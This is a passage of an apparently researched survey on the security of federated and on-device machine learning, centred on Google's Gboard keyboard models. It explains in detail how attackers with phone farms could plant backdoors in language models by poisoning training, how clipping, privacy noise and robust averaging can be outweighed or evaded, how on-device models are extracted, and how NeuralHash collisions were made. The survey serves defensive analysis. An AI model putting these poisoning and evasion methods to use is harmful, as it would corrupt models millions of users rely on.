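| Spanish (Spain) | 4.21 million | 1,900 | 3 | 15.4 (0.24%) | 15.8 (0.24%) |
| German | 3.24 million | 930 | 4 | 20.1 (0.31%) | 43.0 (0.66%) |
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.83 million | 530 | 8 | 78.3 (1.2%) | 150.9 (2.3%) |

If the attacker's phones took the maximum number of turns, he would have 18 times as much influence on the model for Portugal as on the one for Brazil. Making his phones more available than average would help him little with the Spanish model, because its training run was so long for its population that an average phone had to use almost all its turns anyway.

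Shejwalkar and colleagues express their limits as percentages, which makes large and small languages look equally safe. That may be roughly right for a botnet, because hijacked phones belong to real users, and a botnet that infects one phone in 10,000 everywhere will have few in a small language. A phone farm is different because its owner can set every phone to the language he wants to attack. The check on phones' locations may also be weak, since Google's search-suggestion training unintentionally included Indian phones.

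Google could protect a small language by training one model for several countries, as it did for Spanish in Latin America. More honest phones would reduce the attacker's share, but a backdoor that survived would reach users in all those countries. In the new system, changing the cohort size or the number of rounds would not reduce the attacker's share. If the servers use every upload equally often, his share of the places equals his share of the uploads. To reduce it, Google would have to collect more honest uploads or accept fewer malicious ones.

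## Defences and what they cost

Collecting more honest data reduces an attacker's share of training. Other defences limit what each malicious phone can do, keep malicious phones out of training, or catch a corrupted model before release. Google's published accounts of Gboard describe clipping, noise and live tests, and Google's training system uses device attestation. Much of the academic research is instead about comparing the phones' updates with each other, which is hard to do while protecting users' privacy.

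### Clipping

Clipping shrinks any update longer than a limit C to length C. If k of the n clients in a round are malicious, they can add at most kC to the sum of the updates, so the most they can move the average is:

largest shift in one round = kC / n

Talwar and colleagues give the same limit for the system they propose at Apple. In the earlier estimate for an English Gboard model, 10,000 malicious phones filled an average of 5.5 places in each cohort of 6,500:

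5.5 × C / 6,500 = 0.00085C

Without clipping, a single phone could move the model any distance. When each update is clipped to a maximum length C, all 10,000 phones together move the model by less than a thousandth of C per round. But if they pushed in the same direction for all 5,000 rounds and nothing counteracted them, the total shift would be about 4.2C.

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) tested sudden and slow attacks on two image tasks, handwritten digits with 30 clients per round and CIFAR-10 with 40. An attacker who took part in a single round could plant a backdoor by multiplying their update by 30 or 100. A clipping limit of 4 for the digits and 5 for CIFAR-10 stopped this, even when the attacker knew the limit and adapted to it.

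They then gave the attacker one place in every round. The results depended on how common the targeted inputs were.

| | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's share of each round | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Backdoor accuracy on common inputs | Below 10% throughout | Below 10% throughout |
| Rounds until backdoor accuracy on rare inputs reached 50% | 75 | 500 |

Clipping also became less effective as the number of attackers grew. The backdoor on common digits almost never worked when 6.6% of the clients in a round were malicious, but worked more than half the time at 26.7%.

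Lycklama and colleagues consider slow attacks a minor concern for real products because the server is unlikely to pick the same attacker round after round. This argument is weak for Gboard, whose cohorts are so large that an attacker with 10,000 phones would have some in almost every round. The attacker would still be at a disadvantage, because these phones would make up only 0.085% of each round, about a thirtieth of the smaller share in the table.

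The limit has to be close to the length of an honest update. If it is too high, attackers can scale up their updates, and if it is too low, honest phones lose much of what they learned and training slows down. Honest updates also get shorter as the model improves, so a fixed limit lets attackers exceed them by more late in training. Lycklama and colleagues therefore had the phones report the lengths of their updates and set the limit at 1.5 times the median. Attackers can lie about their lengths, but they can't control the median unless they make up half the cohort.

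In the CIFAR-10 simulation by Shejwalkar and colleagues, a model trained with clipping was as accurate as one trained with a plain average (86.6%), and clipping added hardly any work for the server. Google has clipped updates when training Gboard's language models since it introduced differential privacy in 2022. In Google's older system, however, phones clipped their own updates. Lycklama and colleagues reject this as a defence because a malicious phone can skip the step.

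### Privacy noise

Gboard's training also adds random noise to the sum of the clipped updates to hide each person's contribution. *FL-Defender* (Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer, 2022) lists clipping with noise among the existing defences against poisoning, because noise can reduce the effect of malicious updates.

The noise multiplier for the English model was 5.16, so the noise in a round has a standard deviation of roughly 5.16C in any one direction, where C is the clipping norm. If 5.5 malicious clients all push in that direction, they add 5.5C, which is about the size of the noise in a single round.

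Over many rounds, the attack grows faster than the noise. After T rounds, a steady push totals 5.5C × T, while independent noise grows only to about 5.16C × √T because random changes in opposite directions partly cancel out.

| Rounds | Steady push | Typical total noise | Push divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5C | 5.16C | 1.1 |
| 100 | 550C | 51.6C | 10.7 |
| 5,000 | 27,500C | 365C | 75 |

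Noise could still mask the effect of a small attack. A hundred phones with 2.75 turns each could add at most 275C over the whole run, which is less than the typical noise. Noise alone would not stop an attacker with 10,000 phones.

The calculation leaves out honest clients' corrections, which are strong unless the trigger is rare. An attacker who can only supply false examples would also struggle to keep sending full-size updates, because the updates shrink once the model has learned those examples.

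Gboard's training algorithm also correlates the noise between rounds, so the total builds up more slowly than it would with independent noise. The table's noise figures assume independent noise and therefore don't describe a real Gboard run, which would have even less noise to hide an attacker's steady push on the model.

Differential privacy gives a formal guarantee against a single attacker, because one phone's data, true or false, can hardly change which models are likely to result. The guarantee weakens quickly for groups. If k phones act together, they can shift a noisy sum k times as far, which raises the privacy loss from 1/(2z²) to k²/(2z²), where z is the noise multiplier. A privacy budget of 0.232 for one phone therefore becomes 23.2 for ten phones and 2,320 for a hundred, which guarantees practically nothing.

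Google already adds noise to protect privacy, so any protection the noise gives against poisoning involves no further loss of accuracy. Adding more noise just to stop backdoors would not be worthwhile, because it would also make the model's ordinary predictions worse.

### Robust averaging

Robust averaging tries to leave malicious updates out instead of shrinking them. Suppose five phones send these updates for one parameter, and the last comes from an attacker:

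+0.09, +0.10, +0.11, +0.12, +10.00

The average is +2.08. The median, or middle number, is +0.11, and it would stay the same even if the attacker sent a million. The trimmed mean is also +0.11, because it drops the highest and lowest numbers. Krum, on which Multi-Krum is based, uses only the update closest to its neighbours.

These rules can also remove honest people's data. Suppose nobody is attacking and only one of the five phones has typed a certain word. Its update raises that word's parameter, and the other four lower it slightly:

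−0.01, −0.01, −0.01, −0.01, +0.50

The average is +0.09, so the model learns the word. The median and the trimmed mean are both −0.01, so the model becomes less likely to suggest it.

The median could do this to most of a keyboard's vocabulary. Gboard's first federated next-word model learned from about 400 sentences per phone, or roughly 2,000 words. If everyone typed a given word at the same rate, it would have to make up about one in 2,900 of all words typed to appear on half the phones. At most 2,900 of the model's 10,000 words could be that common. The problem would be worse for dialect words, local names and other words that only a minority types.

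Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer likewise report that the median and the trimmed mean perform worse when clients hold different kinds of data, because these rules discard most of the information. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared several rules on CIFAR-10 images divided unevenly among 1,000 clients:

| Rule | Accuracy | How the server's work grows with n clients |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.6% | Lowest cost |
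| Clipping, then averaging | 86.6% | Lowest cost |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% | n log n |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% | n² |
| Median | 84.2% | n log n |
| Krum | 46.9% | n² |

Krum did very badly because it used only one client's update. The trimmed mean and Multi-Krum lost little or nothing, so robust averaging doesn't always harm a model. But sorting images into ten categories is a much simpler task than predicting what people type, so the losses could be larger for a keyboard model. Krum and Multi-Krum would also have to compare about 21 million pairs of updates in each round of 6,500 phones.

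Attackers can also design updates to get past these rules. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that works because many robust rules keep the result within a certain distance of the honest average but don't ensure that it points the same way. If the honest average is +0.05 and the rule allows an error of 0.10, attackers could bring the result down to −0.05 and reverse the training. In another attack, aimed at Krum, attackers submit several similar malicious updates, so that each has close neighbours and Krum may choose one.

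Other defences sort the updates into groups and reject any group that looks malicious. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rule that always makes two groups and rejects the smaller one discards honest updates in rounds with no attack. Some rules penalise updates that are too similar, on the theory that attackers coordinate. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer note that these rules also penalise honest people who have similar data.

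*EnCAgg* proposes using a few clients known to be honest as a reference. A keyboard company could use its employees' phones for this, but employees may not type like other users.

Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote in 2021 that plain averaging was the only rule for combining updates used in real applications. Google's later papers on Gboard describe adding clipping and noise, but the training still sums the updates.

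### Checking updates that the server cannot see

Robust averaging requires each phone's individual update, which secure aggregation hides from the server. In the earlier example with three phones, the server received the masked numbers 71, −8 and −57. Their sum was correct, but their median, −8, was unrelated to the true contributions of 6, 6 and −6. The server also can't check whether each phone clipped its update.

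Ordinary secure aggregation doesn't guarantee a correct total. Lycklama and colleagues explain that a malicious phone can use one mask on its update and give the other participants information about a different one. The masks then don't cancel out, and the total can be any number.

The RoFL system makes each phone prove that its hidden update is within the limit. The phone first sends a commitment, which hides the update from the server and prevents the phone from changing it later. The server can add the commitments together and check that they match the total. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the update is within the limit without revealing anything else about it. If the proof fails, the server discards the update and flags the phone.

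Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *EIFFeL*, designed a more general system in which the phones check each other:

1. The server publishes a test that every update must pass, such as a maximum length.
2. Each phone splits its update and a proof into coded pieces and gives every other phone in the round one piece of each. A small group of phones can't reconstruct the update from its pieces.
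3. The phones check their pieces and report to the server, which can find the correct result even if some of them lie.
4. The phones add up their pieces of the accepted updates, and the server reconstructs only the total.

EIFFeL works if fewer than about a third of the phones in the round are malicious. It removes bad updates and continues with the rest. If the server could only detect a bad update and cancel the round, one attacker could stop training altogether.

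EIFFeL trained a digit classifier in 2.4 seconds per round with 100 clients, a tenth of them malicious, and the model was as accurate as one trained without an attack. But the computing time grows with the square of the number of clients, so 6,500 clients would need about 4,200 times as long, or nearly three hours per round, for the same small model. It also grows in proportion to the length of the update. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used updates of 1,000 numbers by default in their speed tests, while Gboard models have millions of parameters.

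Apple's proposed system, described by Talwar and colleagues, uses two servers to make the checks more efficient. Each phone splits its contribution between the servers, which verify a proof together without either seeing the contribution. Privacy requires only one of the servers to be honest, but both must be honest for the result to be correct. Lycklama and colleagues used a single server because they thought companies would find it hard to set up independent ones.

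All these proofs show that an update meets a rule, not that the phone computed it from real data. An attacker can still send any harmful update that meets the rule. Instead of writing the update (model poisoning), he may only need to corrupt the phone's training data (data poisoning). When Lycklama and colleagues enforced a clipping limit, data poisoning achieved at least 60% of the backdoor accuracy of model poisoning on common inputs. The two were about equally effective at making the model memorise random noise.

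RoFL and EIFFeL are research prototypes, and Apple's design is a proposal. None of the three papers describes a launched phone product that uses these proofs.

### Device attestation

Device attestation is meant to keep attackers out of training rather than limit what they can send. The phone proves to the server that its hardware and software are genuine. Google's production system was using it by 2019.

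Device attestation is most useful against cheap fake clients, such as the laptop emulators proposed for PoisonedFL. Requiring certified devices also excludes most of the hijacked TV boxes in large botnets. An attacker then has to buy real phones or break into other people's.

Attestation can also conflict with anonymity, because the proof may identify the device. Talwar and colleagues suggest two ways around this. A trusted execution environment (TEE) could check the proof, make sure the device hasn't already contributed, and remove the identifying information before passing the contribution on. Alternatively, one organisation could check the device and another could issue an anonymous token, so that only the first would know the device and only the second would know the token's purpose.

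Both methods can limit each device to one contribution per collection, which prevents an attacker from using one genuine phone to imitate thousands. Talwar and colleagues also propose that servers reject a batch if contributions arrive at more than twice the expected rate. This would catch a flood of fake clients, but not the attacker in the earlier estimate, whose 10,000 phones would add less than 0.1% to 11.8 million uploads. That is far less than ordinary daily variation. Even in a language with a tenth as many users, the phones would add less than 1%.

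A strict check also excludes honest users whose phones are uncertified or modified, so the model learns less from them.

### What training on servers changes

In Gboard's newest system, a phone uploads encrypted examples, and a published program inside a trusted execution environment calculates the updates. The attacker can no longer see the model, control the timing, multiply an update, skip clipping or choose values for individual parameters.

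This should prevent clients from poisoning the model, provided that the TEE is secure and the program handles malformed uploads safely. That is an inference from the design, and Daly and colleagues do not claim it for their system. They mention model poisoning only when describing Intel's OpenFL, which puts TEEs on the participants' own machines and lets the server check which code produced an update before accepting it.

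Data poisoning is still possible, because a phone can upload false sentences and the program will train on them as it would on real ones. The attacker has less control than one who writes the update directly, because some updates can't come from any set of examples. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient is always 1 or 0, because a slight rise in one of the numbers either raises the output by the same amount or doesn't change it. An attacker who writes the update directly can replace that gradient with any value, which false examples can't do.

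This is a large improvement if the server previously trusted phones to clip their own updates, because one modified phone could have ruined a round. If the server already enforced clipping, the improvement is smaller, since data poisoning can do much of what model poisoning can when updates are clipped.

TEEs also make new defences possible. For example, the program could limit how many examples it accepts from each phone, whereas in the older system a phone reported its own number of examples, so an attacker could lie. Such a limit worked well against untargeted data poisoning in tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues.

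The program could also compare individual updates, or look for the same unusual sentence on thousands of phones, without showing Google anyone's text. This would remove the conflict between robust averaging and secrecy, although the median would still discard minority data. Google would have to redo its privacy calculations, because the current ones assume a noisy sum. Daly and colleagues do not report using any of these checks.

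Publishing the program lets attackers study its defences before they upload anything, which is a small disadvantage. Google could keep some settings private, but a defence is weak if it works only when attackers don't understand it.

### Tests before release and rollback

Google's live tests would catch a model that has become worse overall, but could easily miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. Defences that score each update by its effect on accuracy have the same weakness, as Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer note.

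Engineers could look for backdoors directly by testing thousands of phrases an attacker might choose, such as the names of politicians, companies and ethnic groups, and flagging any suggestion that differs sharply from the previous model's. The tests would take little computing time, but people would have to review the flagged suggestions. This method would find the attacks most likely to cause a scandal but could easily miss a trigger that nobody thought to test.

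If a company releases a bad model anyway, it can roll back to the previous one. Users lose only the new model's improvements, but someone has to notice the problem first.

Going back to an earlier checkpoint from the same training run is less reliable. If the model suddenly collapsed in round 400, the checkpoint from round 390 should be sound. But if the attacker built up a backdoor over thousands of rounds, earlier checkpoints may contain a weaker version of it. Training from scratch would avoid this, but the attacker's phones could contribute again unless Google had found a way to exclude them.

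The privacy protections make such a repair harder. In the older system, Google kept no individual updates to investigate. In the newest one, the encrypted examples exist until their keys expire, but Google's staff can't read them to find the false ones. Google also can't repeat the training without the suspicious uploads, because the TEE's limit on restarts prevents the program from starting over. Unless the original access policy allowed another program to use the same data, Google would have to collect new examples.

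## What attackers can do with a model already on the phone

Rolling back a bad model doesn't retrieve the copies people have already made. An app needs its model's parameters to make predictions on the phone, so the phone's owner can often find the file, copy it to a computer and run it as often as they like. The company doesn't see this use and can't limit it. Suliman and Leith's attack on Gboard, described earlier, began with the next-word model they had extracted from the app.

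An attacker with a copy of the model could use it in a competing product, look for inputs that fool it, or try to recover private text that it memorised during training. None of this requires the attacker to take part in training.

### How many Android apps leave their models unprotected

An Android app arrives as a compressed package that anyone can unpack. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) searched 46,753 apps for machine-learning software and model files. It checked whether each file was encrypted by measuring how random its contents were, because encrypted data is almost indistinguishable from random data.

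| App store | Apps collected | Apps with a model on the phone | Share of those with encrypted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 12,711 | 178 | 26% |
| Tencent My App | 2,192 | 159 | 59% |
| 360 Mobile Assistant | 31,850 | 1,131 | 66% |
| All three | 46,753 | 1,468 | 59% |

The other 602 apps (41%) had no protection, so anyone could steal their models by downloading and unpacking the app. Of the 6,522 model files, 4,254 (65%) were unprotected, though the paper gives this share as 77%.

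Encryption did not always protect models, because an app has to decrypt its model before using it. Sun and colleagues ran apps on their own phones and searched the memory for decrypted models with a standard debugging tool. They tried 82 apps, got the machine-learning feature to run in 29, and recovered models from 18 of those (62%, though the paper gives 66%). Many apps share models from the same supplier, so these 18 successes exposed the models in 347 apps. The team also recovered the models from a lending app that had encrypted each one and then encrypted the archive containing them.

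The 62% is not an estimate for all encrypted apps, because the team picked the Chinese apps partly for their popularity, and many apps would not run the feature without a local phone number or bank account. The tool was also deliberately simple, so a skilled attacker might have done better.

In *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (2024), Nayan, Guo and colleagues repeated both tests on newer apps. They collected about 210,000 Android packages from 2020 onwards and found 16,500 models, about 3,000 of them distinct. They could directly copy 48.81% of all the models, or 33.83% of the distinct ones. The first figure is lower than the 65% in the older study, but the two teams collected different apps, so developers may not have become more careful. Within the newer collection, the share that could be copied rose over the four years.

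They had much less success extracting encrypted models from memory. Only 27 distinct encrypted models were in formats the older tool could handle. The team tried ten and recovered no complete, usable model. Some apps blocked the debugging tool, others required an account, and the tool often couldn't tell where a model began and ended in memory. *THEMIS* (2025) reports a pilot test in which an earlier memory-extraction method failed on nearly half of the encrypted models. Encryption therefore makes it hard to collect models in bulk, but an attacker who wants one particular model can spend weeks on a single app.

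### What a stolen model is worth

Sun and colleagues estimated that stealing a model could save an attacker about $772,000 in development costs, almost all of it a year's pay for five engineers. A licence to use one supplier's face-recognition software offline cost $50,000 to $200,000 a year.

A stolen keyboard model would be harder to sell. It would give a rival the benefit of typing data from millions of phones, which it couldn't easily collect itself, but the rival would still need a decoder and a keyboard that people wanted to use. The theft alone would not harm Gboard users.

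It is also hard to keep a model secret when phones help to train it, because every client has a full description of the model, as Enthoven and Al-Ars point out. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) claim in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a review of attacks and defences, that federated learning makes theft harder because it splits the model among many participants, but federated averaging does not split the model.

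### Why a copy makes a model easier to fool

An attacker with the parameters can apply the calculation behind gradient descent to an image instead of the model. He leaves the parameters alone and calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error, then changes every pixel in the direction that makes the error larger:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∂L/∂x)

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, L is the model's error on the correct answer, and ε is the most that any pixel may change. The sign is +1 or −1 for each pixel.

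Suppose a simple model multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An attacker who knows the weights can change every pixel by 0.01 in the harmful direction and shift the total by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. If the attacker chose the directions at random, the changes would look just as faint, but most would cancel and the total would typically shift by only 0.01, a hundredth as much.

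An attacker without the parameters could work out the directions by changing one pixel at a time and watching the output, which would take about 10,000 queries here. Cleverer methods need far fewer. Tsiatsikas and colleagues list one attack on phone models, GenDroid, with a success rate of 99.12% using 77 queries. A company could notice and block thousands of strange queries to its server, but not queries to a model on the attacker's own phone.

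Apps often carry a compiled model that can make predictions but has no code for calculating the gradients attackers use to work out misleading changes to an input. Earlier attackers therefore found these changes on a stand-in model and hoped they would also fool the real one. *Investigating White Box Attacks for On Device Models* (2024) describes a way to convert compiled models back into a form that supports gradients, tested on 244 models in TensorFlow Lite, Google's format for phones. The attack success rate rose from 10.23% to 89.03%, and the changes to the input could be a hundred times smaller.

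Text is harder to alter subtly than an image because a letter can't be changed slightly, as a pixel's color can. Attackers can still use the model's gradients to find promising replacement words and then test them. They have little opportunity to do this with a keyboard, because its users type their own text. They have more control over a message that Smart Reply will read, a web page on which someone will use Smart Text Selection, or a sound that may wake Google Assistant. Fooling these features would usually cause a bad suggestion or an unwanted activation.

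An attack can do more harm when the model controls access to something. Sun and colleagues found 872 apps with models for liveness detection, which checks that the camera is pointed at a real person and not a photograph. More than 100 apps in the study used models on the phone for banking or loans.

About a third of the attack papers that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed concern adversarial examples, but none of the 44 defence papers do. This is partly because their search required phrases such as "on-device model", which excluded most general research on making models harder to fool. The gap still suggests that few researchers have tested those defences on phones.

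An attacker can also edit the copy. DeepPayload, one of the attacks the review lists, inserts a backdoor into an app's finished model, and researchers found 54 of 116 apps vulnerable to it. The attacker then has to persuade people to install the altered app. If he had poisoned the model during training instead, the company itself would deliver it to users.

### Apple's NeuralHash

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to check photos for known child sexual abuse material as iPhones uploaded them to iCloud. A neural network on the phone, NeuralHash, would turn each photo into a 96-bit code called a hash, and Apple's system would compare that hash with the hashes of known illegal images. NeuralHash was supposed to give a resized or recompressed copy of a photo the same hash as the original, whereas an ordinary hash changes completely if one pixel changes.

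According to Apple's technical summary, the company trained the NeuralHash network on pairs of images so that an original and its altered copy would get similar codes and unrelated images would get different ones. Apple did not use federated learning to train it.

Within two weeks, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar found a version of the model in iOS and published instructions for running it on an ordinary computer. Cory Cornelius, a security researcher, soon posted a grey, noisy image with the same hash as a photograph of a dog. Two different images with the same hash are called a collision. Anish Athalye then released a program that used gradients to alter an image until its hash matched a chosen one. He could calculate the gradients because he had the model's parameters.

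Apple told the news site Motherboard that the extracted model was a generic version, not the one it planned to launch. Under Apple's design, an attacker trying to frame someone would also have needed about 30 matching images in the victim's iCloud library. Those images would have had to match under a second, secret hash on Apple's servers and then pass review by a person, who would have rejected images of grey noise.

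Those checks applied only to photos that had already matched, so they would not have stopped someone from hiding an illegal image by altering it slightly until NeuralHash gave it a different code. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) demonstrated both kinds of attack in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*.

Apple postponed the plan in September 2021, citing feedback from customers, advocacy groups and researchers, and said in December 2022 that it had abandoned it. The collisions were not the only reason. Privacy groups had objected before anyone extracted the model, mainly because they feared governments would make Apple search for other material. Having the model on phones helped Apple's critics as well as potential attackers, because outsiders could test it before the scheme began. Outsiders could also test a released keyboard model for backdoors.

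### What federated training adds

NeuralHash was open to these attacks without any federated training. When a company copies a model to millions of phones, everyone with the same release has the same parameters, so an input that fools the attacker's copy will normally fool everyone else's.

Training on phones can give attackers early access to a model. In Gboard's older system, participants' phones downloaded checkpoints days or weeks before the finished model came out. An attacker could use a late checkpoint to prepare adversarial examples for release day, although he would need to test them again because further training rounds might have changed the model. The advantage is temporary because he could soon get the finished model anyway. In Gboard's newest system, phones no longer receive checkpoints, so attackers can't get this early access.

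In *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022), Kim, Singh and colleagues studied attacks between participants. One client used its own model to create adversarial examples and then tried them on other clients' models. The attacks worked best when all clients shared one model, less well when each had a personalised version, and least well when clients had trained separately. But training separately also lowers accuracy, because clients don't benefit from each other's data.

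The team's defence had clients create their own adversarial examples and train on them with the correct labels, with weaker devices doing less of this work. It improved resistance to other participants' attacks by 62% in relative terms compared with ordinary federated training on adversarial examples, but it would also make phones do more work.

Other research concerns participants who try to reconstruct each other's data. Enthoven and Al-Ars describe an attack in which a malicious client uses the shared model to generate images resembling a victim's. The client then trains on these images with false labels, so that the victim's next updates correct the error and reveal more detail. The attacker and victim must have one category of data in common, and each must have a category that the other lacks. Enthoven and Al-Ars consider this requirement unrealistic in a large population, where the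 attacker also can't choose who else trains and averaging weakens the attacker's influence.

### Testing a language model for memorised text

If one person's address influenced a language model's parameters strongly enough, someone with a copy of the finished model could type the first few words of it and have the model complete the address.

Researchers test for this by planting secrets. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019) added made-up phrases, which they called canaries, to the training data. One might be "my locker code is" followed by four random digits. After training, they ranked all the possible endings by the probability the model gave them. They then calculated the canary's exposure:

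exposure = log₂(number of possible phrases) − log₂(rank of the planted phrase)

With four digits there are 10,000 possible phrases:

| Rank of the planted phrase | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 |
| 100 | 6.6 |
| 5,000 | 1.0 |

The digits are random, so general knowledge of English can't help the model predict them. If the planted phrase ranks first out of 10,000, the model has almost certainly memorised it.

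In *Understanding Unintended Memorization in Federated Learning* (2020), Thakkar, Ramaswamy and colleagues used canaries to compare training methods. They simulated federated training on posts from Stack Overflow, a website for programmers. Models memorised fewer canaries when the training data was grouped by user instead of shuffled together. Federated averaging reduced memorisation further, and models trained with strong differential privacy memorised least.

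Grouping the data by person helps because all of one person's copies of a phrase then enter training together, in one contribution among many. When the data is shuffled, the copies are spread across many batches, and each batch can reinforce the phrase again.

*Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data* (Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues, 2020) reports a test on Google's real training system. The team trained a next-word model on phones, with clipping and noise, and added artificial devices that held canaries. Each canary was on between one and 16 devices, with up to 200 copies per device. The canaries the team recovered had many copies across several devices, and it could not recover any that were on only one device.

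This fits the weaker guarantee that differential privacy gives groups of devices. A family's address, for example, might be on five phones and so have less protection than a phrase that only one person types.

The evidence that differential privacy itself reduces memorisation comes mainly from the simulations, because the production test had no matching model without clipping and noise. Canary tests show only what a particular search could recover, and a better search might find more. The privacy budget limits leakage from any search, but the limit can be very loose, as it was for the European Portuguese model.

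A small vocabulary also limits what a keyboard model can reveal. Gboard's first federated next-word model had a vocabulary of 10,000 words, so it could not have reproduced a password or an unusual surname outside that list. It could still have reproduced a private sentence made of common words.

Some attackers want to know only whether a certain person's data was in the training set. Tsiatsikas and colleagues list an attack that determined this with 92% accuracy on five data sets on people's physical activity. Those data sets are too different from typed text for the figure to apply to a keyboard.

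### Encryption and isolated hardware

Encrypting a model file takes very little time. Nayan and colleagues measured 0.05 seconds to encrypt a 1 MB file on a Pixel 6 phone and 0.02 seconds to decrypt it. The app can decrypt the file once when it loads the model, so decryption need not slow down each prediction. Keeping the key secret is harder because the app needs it to decrypt the file, and some developers have shipped the key in the same package as the model.

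*Smart App Attack* (2022) recommends encrypting the list of labels as well, since a thief can use it to interpret the model's outputs. Developers can also turn a model into program code or strip out its readable names. Sun and colleagues did not count this as protection, because a thief can often run a model without understanding how it works.

A stronger method is to decrypt and run the model in a TEE on the phone. Nayan and colleagues explain that TEEs on phones usually have little memory and run models slowly. Many can't easily use the phone's graphics processor, which more than half of the apps in *Mind Your Weight(s)* relied on for speed.

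ShadowNet, a research system, runs the most sensitive layers in the TEE and sends the rest, with their parameters disguised, to the graphics processor. Nayan and colleagues reproduced its published results with an emulated TEE, but preparing each model took a lot of manual work, and they could not test ShadowNet on the models they had collected from apps.

Isolation can also leak information through timing. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers timed each operation on a phone's graphics processor and worked out the model's structure with 97.2% accuracy, even when the operations' names were hidden. The attack reveals how the layers fit together but not the parameters.

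Neither encryption nor isolation stops the phone's owner from giving the model inputs and recording its outputs. The owner could search for adversarial examples by trial and error, or type the start of a sentence and see how the keyboard completes it. To stop a model from revealing memorised text, a company has to keep the text out of the parameters, which is the purpose of differential privacy.

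### Android's AISeal

On 7 October 2026 Google introduced AISeal, an isolated area on Android phones for AI features that use personal data. In May, Help Net Security's *Android pushes new scam, theft, and AI protections in 2026 update wave* (2026) had already listed it among the changes in Android 17. AISeal uses a protected virtual machine, a separate system running on the same phone. According to Android Open Source Project's *Android Virtualization Framework (AVF) overview*, Android can't access this machine even if an attacker has taken over Android. A small program called pKVM enforces the separation, and Google says pKVM has passed a security certification.

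*Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026), Google's announcement, describes three uses for AISeal. It can store a searchable database of personal information such as messages and calendar entries, run AI models, and host assistants that combine the two. For example, an assistant could read someone's calendar inside the protected area and release only a summary.

AISeal's stated purpose is to protect personal data, and only its storage is in use so far. Ang and Jiang say that running models inside AISeal will come through "future integrations" with AICore, the Android service that runs large models on the phone. El Balad (2026), in an Arabic report titled *A black box inside your phone*, says that Google has begun to roll out the protected storage but has not said when models will run there or which phones have the storage. Google is still working on giving the protected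 area direct access to the phone's AI chip.

AISeal therefore does not yet protect model parameters. It could if Google encrypted a model before delivering it and allowed only the protected machine to decrypt it. Even the owner of a phone with a compromised operating system could then have trouble copying the file. But Google's announced plans are for large models run through AICore, and a keyboard's small model would need to move into the protected machine too.

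That move may not be simple. Farina, Della Corte and colleagues (2026), who study running AI inside these virtual machines on phones in *AnBridge*, note that developers have to follow a new programming model to move existing AI code into them. A keyboard would also have to send text into the protected machine and get suggestions back within about 20 milliseconds, possibly several times per word.
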